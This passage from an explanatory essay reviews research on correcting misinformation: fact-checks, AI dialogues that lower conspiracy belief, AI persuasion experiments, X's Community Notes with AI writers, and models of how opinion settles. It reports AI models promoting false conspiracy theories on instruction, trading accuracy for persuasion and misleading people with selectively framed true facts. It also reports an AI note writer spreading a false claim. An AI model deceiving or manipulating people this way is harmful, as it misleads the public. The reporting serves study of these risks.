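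Most later experiments didn't find the effect. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable case of it, even though they chose issues where it seemed likely. Their four-country study didn't find it either. Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) reviewed tests of nine ways to counter false claims about American elections and concluded that corrections generally work and don't make people distrust accurate information.

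Some people move away from the right answer after a correction. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?* reports that after a fact-check of one false story, 41.4% of young Chinese participants moved toward the right answer, 44.5% didn't change their minds and 14.1% moved away from it. This isn't strong evidence that the fact-check backfired, because some people give different answers when they take the same survey twice.

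### Conversations with AI as correctors

Corrections can reduce belief even in conspiracy theories, where they seemed least likely to work because believers often have an answer to every objection. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

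To find out why this worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first of their two experiments included these versions:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
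| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one, although the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences between the others. Facts therefore seem to account for most of the effect. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than others did. Costello and his co-authors suggest that human correctors might do about as well if they had the same evidence at hand, but few people know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

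The second experiment added a comparison group that talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points after the standard conversation. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. This is encouraging for people trying to correct a public debate, because they can post a message much more easily than they can hold a conversation with everyone. But most people still believed after the standard conversation. Only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

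Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to conspiracy theories about events that are still unfolding, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have extended it to antisemitic conspiracy theories, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily teach people to spot the next false claim. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real, first alone and then after talking to an AI. Their accuracy was 21% higher with the AI's help. When they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. All 67 used the AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline, but they showed no sign of learning.

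### The same tool used to persuade

An AI that can argue people out of a belief can also persuade them to adopt one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. They also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Training models to be more persuasive often made them less accurate too. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training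 and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims probably weren't what changed people's minds. More likely, models persuade by making many claims, and get more of them wrong when they make more. An honest corrector therefore loses little persuasive power by sticking to the truth, though a dishonest speaker also loses little by ignoring it.

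People don't seem to notice whether the claims that persuade them are accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had read more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

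A person who argues with a text-generating system in writing is at a disadvantage even if she is right, because she can answer perhaps one claim while it makes five more.

### When the same model argues both sides

If correctors and propagandists use the same model, correctors could still be more persuasive because they have better evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

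| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, unless it had instructions to be accurate. But arguing for the truth did produce more of the very large changes in belief. With the first model, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

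The instruction to be accurate helped partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out the context, and a fact-checker who looked at such claims one by one would find little to correct.

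A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase it. So developers can give truth an advantage, but they can't enforce that advantage when someone runs a downloaded model without safeguards, as the operators in the New York Times investigation did. Such models can be very persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most convincing replies.

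People who already know the answer are harder to mislead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people reasoning questions, then had an AI argue for the right or the wrong answer. The AI was about as successful with wrong answers as with right ones among people who were only 50% confident, but about 17 percentage points more successful with right answers among those who were 90% confident. Almost all of this gap came from people who were confident in the right answer and kept it. The truth seems to help people keep a right answer more than it helps undecided people find one, so errors are probably easiest to spread on a new topic, where few people have firm views.

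Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. An AI gave advice on four questions, then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth, which the person had originally got right. When people learned the correct answer after each question, an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 67% of them, and one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback in this experiment serves the same purpose as resolution in a market. Premise 6, that sources lose influence when they err, looks doubtful in debates that have no resolution.

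Corrections did repair the damage in the conspiracy experiments. After the first model had argued for a theory, it admitted in a second conversation that it had misled people, then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People correcting claims in public should expect a smaller effect, because here the correction came immediately and from the same source, which admitted its fault. For ethical reasons, the correction also always came last.

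### Beliefs, posts and votes

People can accept a correction without changing how they vote. Before the French presidential election of 2017, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed voters misleading statistics about immigration that Marine Le Pen had used in her campaign. Voters who also saw a fact-check knew the facts better, but they were just as likely to support her as those who saw only the statistics. Nyhan and colleagues found much the same among Donald Trump's supporters in 2016 when they corrected his claims about crime.

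This is another reason why politicians may gain little from correcting errors, but it doesn't contradict premise 5, because the correction did change the belief.

Corrections do better than false claims at changing what people say they would share. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after a conversation with an AI, and to say how likely they were to publish it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22 points. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and even that increase could be due to chance.

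The difference remained among people whose own beliefs hadn't moved in the direction the AI pushed. Perhaps they didn't want to embarrass themselves by posting something that might be false. If people really behave this way, a false belief can spread widely in private and still produce fewer posts than a true one. But nobody in the experiment actually posted anything, so Community Notes data on reposting are a better guide to real behaviour.

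AI persuasion can also increase small donations. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

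### How quickly the effect fades

The pandemic researchers surveyed the same people again some weeks after the fact-checks and found no remaining effect in either the United States or Britain. They could statistically rule out that more than about a quarter of the effect had lasted in the United States, or more than about a third in Britain. The effect of persuasive conversations with AI also fades, but some of it lasts much longer.

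| What people received | Time since then | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 fact-checks, United States | about a month | at most 24% |
| COVID-19 fact-checks, Great Britain | about two months | at most 35% |
| Political conversation with GPT-4o | one month | 36% to 42% |
| Political conversation with newer models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Political conversation with a human | 5 to 10 months | 5%, which could be zero |

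If the effect of the GPT-4o conversations faded at a constant rate, it would halve about every three weeks and be almost gone after ten months. The 14% that did remain with newer models suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. The pandemic was also an unusually hard test, since people kept hearing about COVID-19 from all sides, which may have drowned out the fact-checks.

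A corrector who knows how fast her corrections fade can work out how often to repeat them. Suppose a correction lowers belief in a false claim by $C$ points, and this effect halves every $h_C$ weeks. People also hear the false claim once a week. Each time, their belief rises by $F$ points, and this effect halves every $h_F$ weeks. To keep average belief at its original level, she has to repeat the correction every

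$$T = \frac{C \times h_C}{F \times h_F}$$

weeks. With $C = 10$ and $F = 2$, this gives:

| Half-life of the correction | Falsehood's half-life is 3 weeks | Falsehood's half-life is 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | every 1.7 weeks | every 0.8 weeks |
| 3 weeks | every 5 weeks | every 2.5 weeks |
| 6 weeks | every 10 weeks | every 5 weeks |

If both effects halve every three weeks, one correction every five weeks is enough to keep average belief at about its original level. Belief would still swing from about 5 points below that level just after a correction to about 5 points above it just before the next. To stop belief from ever rising above its original level, she would have to repeat the correction about every three weeks.

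The formula assumes that the effects add up and that the tenth correction works as well as the first. The pandemic study gives some support for the second assumption, because fact-checks worked about as well on people who had already seen them once. Porter and Wood's figures are more favourable to correctors than the example. A fact-check moved belief more than eight times as far as one exposure to the false claim, so if both effects faded at the same rate, one correction every eight weeks would be enough.

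Repeating a correction also raises its cost. The health insurer's letters cost $4,000 and saved it $15,000. If it has to send them every five weeks for a year to keep those savings, they cost about $40,000, which is more than they save. Because corrections fade, correctors who can reach people for free, such as a newspaper with regular readers, have an advantage.

### Attention in the laboratory and outside it

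Almost all of these results come from paid participants. The conversations in the 2025 political experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and the typical one in the 2026 experiments with human persuaders lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the pandemic study couldn't choose to read something else instead of the fact-checks. Someone who sees a correction while scrolling on a phone may look at it for two seconds.

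A correction's format probably matters less than whether people pay attention to it. The single message in *Just the Facts* had roughly 80% of the effect of a full conversation, and a 200-word message in the 2025 political experiments had about 70%. If only one believer in a hundred reads a message that lowers belief by 12 points, average belief among all believers falls by 0.12 points.

People sometimes start such conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics or whether a rumour is true. Someone who asks about the blood-pressure drug already wants an answer, so the corrector doesn't have to compete for attention. The accuracy of the answer then depends mostly on the company that built the model.

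Propagandists also have trouble getting people's attention. To use an AI that could talk someone into a conspiracy theory in 14 minutes, they first have to find people willing to talk to a stranger's bot for that long.

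## Community Notes, with human and AI writers

On a social network, a correction has to reach people while the false claim is still spreading. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from Community Notes, a system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write corrections to other people's posts and rate those corrections to help decide which ones everyone sees. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check how well it works.

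### How X chooses which notes to show

Twitter, now X, started Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. It began showing notes to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading proposes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If raters who usually disagree with each other approve of it, X gives it the status "helpful" and shows it to everyone under the post. Most notes never get a verdict and keep the status "needs more ratings".

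X doesn't use a simple majority, because one political side could then outvote the other. The algorithm introduced in *Birdwatch* (2022) predicts how person $u$ will rate note $n$, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$ and the note's slant is $f_n$, so their product is large when a note leans the rater's way. The remaining approval goes into $i_n$, the note's helpfulness. The algorithm infers viewpoints from people's past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints closely match left and right.

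The main version of the algorithm shows a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some other conditions are met (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Suppose 90 left-leaning people ($f_u = -1$) and 10 right-leaning people ($f_u = 1$) rate two notes, and both groups would rate an average note 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 100% | 80% |
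| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0% | 60% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 78% |
| Slant ($f_n$) | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Helpfulness ($i_n$) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A is more popular, but its support comes from one side.

The algorithm also holds back notes with few ratings. In effect, it gives every note about nine imaginary ratings that contain no support. If a note has $k$ real ratings, and they are on average $\bar{r}$ higher than those raters would give an average note, then

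$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 9}.$$

With the same starting point of 0.2 and equal support from both sides, a note needs this much approval:

| Number of ratings | Share of raters who have to find the note helpful |
|---|---|
| 9 | 100% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 60% |

X's own team confirms that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can be displayed. This rule prevents a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a note displayed, but it also delays good notes. Displayed notes are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, cites a review of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

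### Why a large effect makes little difference overall

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. For each post that received a helpful note, they built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes were never shown. After the notes appeared, the posts got 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison.

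Other studies also found that notes have a large effect. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found that notes cut retweets by almost half. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that across 237,677 posts, notes reduced spread by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that a user would delete the post. Corrected users don't seem to become more careful, though, judging by *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

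These reductions apply only to what happens after the note appears. Over a post's whole life,

$$\text{total reduction} = \text{share of reposts still to come} \times \text{reduction after the note}.$$

In Slaughter and colleagues' data, total reposts fell by only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of them had happened before a note appeared. According to Laprevotte, roughly 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. With 20% still to come, even the 62% reduction would lower total engagement by about 12%.

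Speed therefore matters a great deal:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts | Implied share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Posts that got quick notes may have differed in other ways, but timing alone would probably produce most of the pattern. Notes are still faster than professional fact-checks. Laprevotte reports that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, and cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

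*Supernotes* (2024), which tested whether AI could combine several proposed notes into a better one, reports that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. If the other 9% lose about 12% of their reposts, reposts across all these posts fall by about 1%. The drop could be larger if notes tend to appear on the most popular posts.

An effect of this size would be very hard to detect, because some posts get a thousand times as many reposts as others. This is probably why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in retweets and likes of misleading posts after Twitter launched the notes in the United States and then worldwide. So a note can greatly slow the spread of a single post even if the system as a whole hardly affects the spread of misleading posts.

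X could still reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. In July 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that X would send direct messages about notes. Mehrotra (2026), in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*, reports that these would go to people who had liked, replied to or reposted the post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, says X already seemed to do something similar. Most readers would not get a message, because they don't like, reply to or repost the posts they see. The posts with notes that Slaughter and colleagues studied averaged 2.7 million views but only about 18,000 likes, replies and reposts, less than one for every hundred views.

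### AI systems start writing notes

A note needs a writer and then raters to judge whether it is helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI systems write notes alongside people, while only people decide which notes to show. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025.

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, but it has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes before volunteers see its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. X takes the number of its notes that raters found helpful, subtracts the number they rejected, and divides by the total. A writer that scores 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can publish 500. Like Friedman's traders, AI writers lose influence if their record is bad. But the record measures whether raters find the notes helpful, which only indirectly tests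 whether they are true.

By September 2026, X was showing 86% more helpful notes a day than just before AI writers arrived, according to Miller and colleagues. Most of the AI notes come from X's own system, called the Community Writer. It picks posts that are likely to get a note, drafts notes with versions of X's Grok model, and discards drafts that raters probably won't like. It deletes a published note if the first few ratings are bad. In June 2026 it accounted for:

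| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 41% |
| Ratings used | 22% |
| Helpful notes | 52% |
| Views of helpful notes | 55% |

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. But some people may have decided not to write a note because an AI had already written one.

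The totals suggest that AI writers replaced some human work. For every 100 helpful notes X showed per day before September 2025, practically all by people, it showed 186 a year later. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that X's AI accounts wrote 55% of the helpful notes in September 2026, so people wrote at most 84 of those 186. Some of the decline in human-written notes may have been unrelated to AI. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that many writers were leaving and others replacing them, and that the share of notes rated helpful was only 10% and falling.

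### Are the AI notes any good?

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the first seven months. Raters found 18.0% of AI notes helpful, compared with 8.9% of human ones. The comparison isn't fair, because AI writers mostly work on posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, came closer to a fair test by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' average rating was about 0.10 higher among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. Raters were also more likely to say that the AI notes used neutral language and cited good sources.

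X still showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). On posts that had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Late notes get less attention, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human notes.

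AI writers have since become faster. X gives AI writers with good records earlier access to posts, and by June 2026 the Community Writer proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. But writing notes sooner doesn't speed up the rating. In Purnell's data, notes that got a verdict took a median of 6.0 hours to get it if an AI wrote them and 6.3 hours if a person did.

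AI writers also add notes to posts that don't need them. In Purnell's study, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post didn't need a note. One AI note correctly explained where a cartoon character came from, but the post was a joke.

Even a note that X never shows can mislead people. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly said a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) recounts that raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer had accidentally added to the machine-generated noise, and the screenshots spread its error without X's safeguards.

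### A few accounts write most of the notes

In Purnell's study, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of the helpful ones. Purnell warned that a few unknown operators could introduce a consistent bias, and that users would see far fewer corrections if those operators stopped. Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of the notes people saw. It said a small group of hobbyists and researchers held this power. In October, DiResta reported that X itself ran the six accounts behind more than 90% of AI notes.

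Twitter created the system partly so that it would no longer decide what counted as misinformation. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X's software now strongly influences which posts they consider and what they read about them. If the software tends to miss a certain kind of false claim, raters can correct this only by finding posts that make it and writing the notes themselves.

X says its writer follows the same rules as everyone else's, but DiResta argues that X's writer has an advantage in money and access. In June it produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated helpful. If each draft costs 18 cents, as an AI check does in VEX-Bench, a helpful note costs about $12, compared with $700 for a professional fact-check. But the month's drafts would cost about $43,000, which few volunteers could pay.

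DiResta runs her own AI writer for claims about American elections. She describes this in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". Her bot can't read many official election websites because they block automated visitors, so it often has to wait for a journalist to report what an official has already said. Even good evidence may not be enough for a note to appear. When influencers claimed that someone had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, fact-checkers quickly explained the mistake and both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to be shown.

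### Ratings become the scarce resource

AI has made notes easy to write, but volunteers still have to rate them. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings, and that this share has been fairly stable for three years. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so they had practically no chance of appearing. Meta adopted a similar system when it ended fact-checking in the United States. It shows only 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte.

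If volunteers provide $R$ ratings and each helpful note uses up $q$ of them, counting the ratings spent on notes that fail, the number of helpful notes is

$$H = \frac{R}{q}.$$

Writing more notes doesn't raise $H$ unless it also attracts more raters or lowers $q$. AI writers have lowered $q$. In Purnell's study, their notes took 304 ratings for each helpful note, compared with 908 for notes written by people. The Community Writer also saves ratings by discarding weak drafts and deleting unpopular notes. Someone who submitted thousands of poor notes would use up ratings that good notes need, but X's daily limits protect against this.

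Volunteers gave about 34 million ratings in the seven months Purnell studied, an average of 79 per note. Most of the ratings went to a minority of notes, though there would have been plenty for every note if they had been spread evenly. Purnell proposes sending raters to notes by writers with good records. About 7,000 AI notes had too few ratings for a verdict, and Purnell estimates that about 6,200 of them would have been rated helpful if they had received more ratings. That estimate is probably too high, since people may have ignored many of those notes because the posts were obscure or the corrections unimportant.

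Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers rate an AI's draft note and suggest changes, which the AI can use in a new version. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part. The process needs more work from volunteers, who are already in short supply.

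X could let AI systems rate notes as well. That would remove the shortage of raters, but similar models tend to make the same errors. The notes would also lose the human agreement that makes people trust them.

### Showing notes on the strength of precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes making better use of the ratings volunteers already give. It found about 179,000 undecided notes whose average ratings were good enough but which had too few ratings. Waiting often doesn't help, since 69% of the older notes in this group got no further ratings from established raters after the third day.

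Laprevotte would compare the ratings of each new note with those of notes X has already decided to show. The comparison covers support, opposition, the number of raters and the number with strong political views, each counted separately for the two political sides. X would show a note if:

- its ratings are at least as good on every one of these measures as those of at least five notes that X has shown before;
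- no note that raters rejected had ratings at least as good on every measure;
- it has a minimum amount of support, equal to about eight typical ratings;
- it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

The older notes can be about any subject. They only show how much support X has accepted in the past.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. He judged quality using ratings from people X had shown notes to at random, who are less likely to have a strong interest in the topic.

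| Who would show the note | Number of notes | Random ratings that were "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the new rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| Only X | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Only the new rule | 35,945 | 85.8% |

Using both methods together would increase the number of helpful notes on X by 39%. When both methods would show a note, the new rule would show it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. If the extra notes worked as well as the current ones, notes would reduce reposts overall by about 1.4%, up from about 1%. Showing notes earlier could help more with posts that spread within hours.

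The rule sometimes shows notes too soon. About a third of the extra notes it showed before their status became final no longer qualified once all the ratings were in, so X would have to keep checking them. The test also used old data, so it couldn't measure how people would have rated a note after X displayed it.

People who can't win an argument in the notes can try to influence the raters instead. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated minority of raters stopped helpful notes with a particular slant from appearing, without affecting other notes. Such a campaign is easier to detect than careless rating because fewer notes with that slant appear.

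Laprevotte found that adding the precedent rule would make it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a good note but easier to get a bad one shown. A stricter version narrows the gap but shows fewer notes and shows them later.

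## How noise can distort consensus and persist

People use the consensus in a debate as evidence. Someone who hears that a blood-pressure drug causes cancer can't run a trial herself, so she looks at what other people seem to believe, and her opinion becomes part of what the next person sees. Prices work similarly, since traders both set them and learn from them. An error in the consensus can therefore sustain itself unless the sources that spread it lose influence, as they do under premise 6.

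Suppose she initially thinks the rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and that an honest person is 1.5 times as likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. If five honest people repeat it independently, her estimate should rise to 46%. If one honest person runs all five accounts, it should rise only to 14%. If the accounts belong to an operator who would post the rumour whether or not it was true, it should stay at 10%. She usually can't tell which of these three cases applies.

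In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta describes two ways propagandists exploit this. They use fake accounts to like and share state media posts, which makes a position seem to have more support than it does. Russian state-linked media have also quoted, as evidence, posts by journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented.

### Copying whoever seems to be doing well

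In the basic model of De Long and colleagues, the share of noise traders never changes. In an extension, a few people in each generation switch to whichever strategy earned more in the previous one, much as a pension fund might choose a new money manager by past returns. If $\mu_t$ is the share of noise traders, the next generation's share is

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \zeta\,(R_n - R_i),$$

where $R_n$ and $R_i$ are the returns of noise traders and informed traders, and $\zeta$ is how readily people switch. The two groups earn the same on average when the share is

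$$\mu^* = \frac{(1+r)^2(\rho^{*2}+\sigma^2)}{2\gamma\rho^*\sigma^2},$$

which is the 45% in the earlier example.

If traders imitate those who earn more, this share becomes a tipping point. When noise traders make up 50% of the market, they earn slightly more than informed traders and win converts. The extra noise makes informed traders bet even less against them, which increases the noise traders' advantage. When noise traders start at 40%, they earn less and lose followers, so informed traders bet more against them and the decline speeds up. In the long run, noise traders either take over or practically disappear. A temporary burst of noise that raises their share from 40% to 50% could therefore have a permanent effect.

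If people copy well-being instead of returns, the noise traders' share always shrinks toward zero, because they are worse off on average even when they earn more. De Long and colleagues thought it more realistic that people copy returns, since investors tend to credit a high return to skill and overlook the risk behind it. They also pointed out that noise traders can survive without imitators if new ones keep arriving.

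Noise traders are also harder to eliminate if the asset's dividend is uncertain. Informed traders then limit their bets against noise traders, however few there are. The asset also has to pay a premium for its risk, and optimists earn more of that premium because they hold more of the asset. If the dividend's standard deviation is 0.01, noise traders who start with less than about 39% of the market tend to fall to about 6% and stay there. If it is 0.02, they earn more than informed traders whatever their share, and tend to take over the market.

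These percentages don't apply to public debate, where nobody earns a premium for holding a risky opinion. The distinction between returns and well-being is more useful. People can see how many followers a health influencer has, but rarely how many of those followers became ill after taking the advice. If people choose whom to believe by audience size, they are copying something like returns, and an influencer can keep gaining followers while leaving those followers worse off. A tipping point is also plausible, because experts may stop speaking up once a false belief is common enough to make opposing it unpleasant.

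### When some sources never change their minds

Conversation might still be expected to wear an error down over time. A simple model of opinion shows why it might not. Suppose that in each round of discussion, people give weight $a$ to an informed source that always says $T$ and weight $b$ to a noise source that always says $N$. They give the remaining weight to each other's current opinions. If $x_t$ is the average opinion, then

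$$x_{t+1} = (1-a-b)\,x_t + aT + bN.$$

Opinion stops moving when $x_{t+1} = x_t$, which gives

$$x = \frac{aT + bN}{a+b}.$$

With $a$ = 2% and $b$ = 6%, opinion settles three-quarters of the way from the truth to the noise. It makes no difference where people started:

| Rounds of discussion | Share of noise if everyone starts out right | Share of noise if everyone starts out wrong |
|---|---|---|
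| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 42% | 86% |
| 25 | 66% | 78% |
| 50 | 74% | 75% |
| No limit | 75% | 75% |

Both sources have small weights, and 92% of what people take in each round comes from other people. But those people also got their opinions from the two sources. Discussion passes opinions on without adding evidence, so more discussion only brings the group closer to the same mixture of the two sources.

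*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that in a connected network with at least one stubborn member, even if not everyone talks to everyone else, other people's starting opinions eventually have no effect, and everyone ends up with some mixture of the stubborn members' views. The mixture depends on each person's position in the network. In an example from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), someone who listens equally to two stubborn people ends up halfway between them. If there is only one stubborn source and everyone hears it, directly or through others, they all end up agreeing with it.

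*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who meet at random and move part of the way toward the opinion of whoever they meet. If the stubborn sources disagree, ordinary people never reach a consensus and their opinions keep changing forever, although the average over time settles down. For example, someone who keeps meeting one source at 0 and another at 1, and moves halfway each time, is eventually equally likely to be anywhere in between. A poll on a single day can therefore be a poor guide to each source's influence.

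Correctors in the model can reduce the error by raising $a$ or lowering $b$, but the change must be large. If $b$ stays at 6%, the informed source needs a weight of 54% to bring the noise down to a tenth of the consensus. People's own experience also helps on topics they can check for themselves, such as the price of bread, but not on a war in another country. If they also give 10% weight to that experience, the share of noise falls from 75% to 33%.

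Premise 6 would lower $b$. If people halve the weight they give to the noise source each time they catch it in an error, its share of the consensus falls from 75% to 60% after one error, 43% after two, and 27% after three. But people have to catch the errors first. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to ignore a bad AI adviser only when they were told the right answers. An operator can also replace a discredited account with a new one that has no record of errors.

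### Whether volume buys weight

In the averaging model, a source's weight depends on how much people listen to it, not on how many messages it sends.

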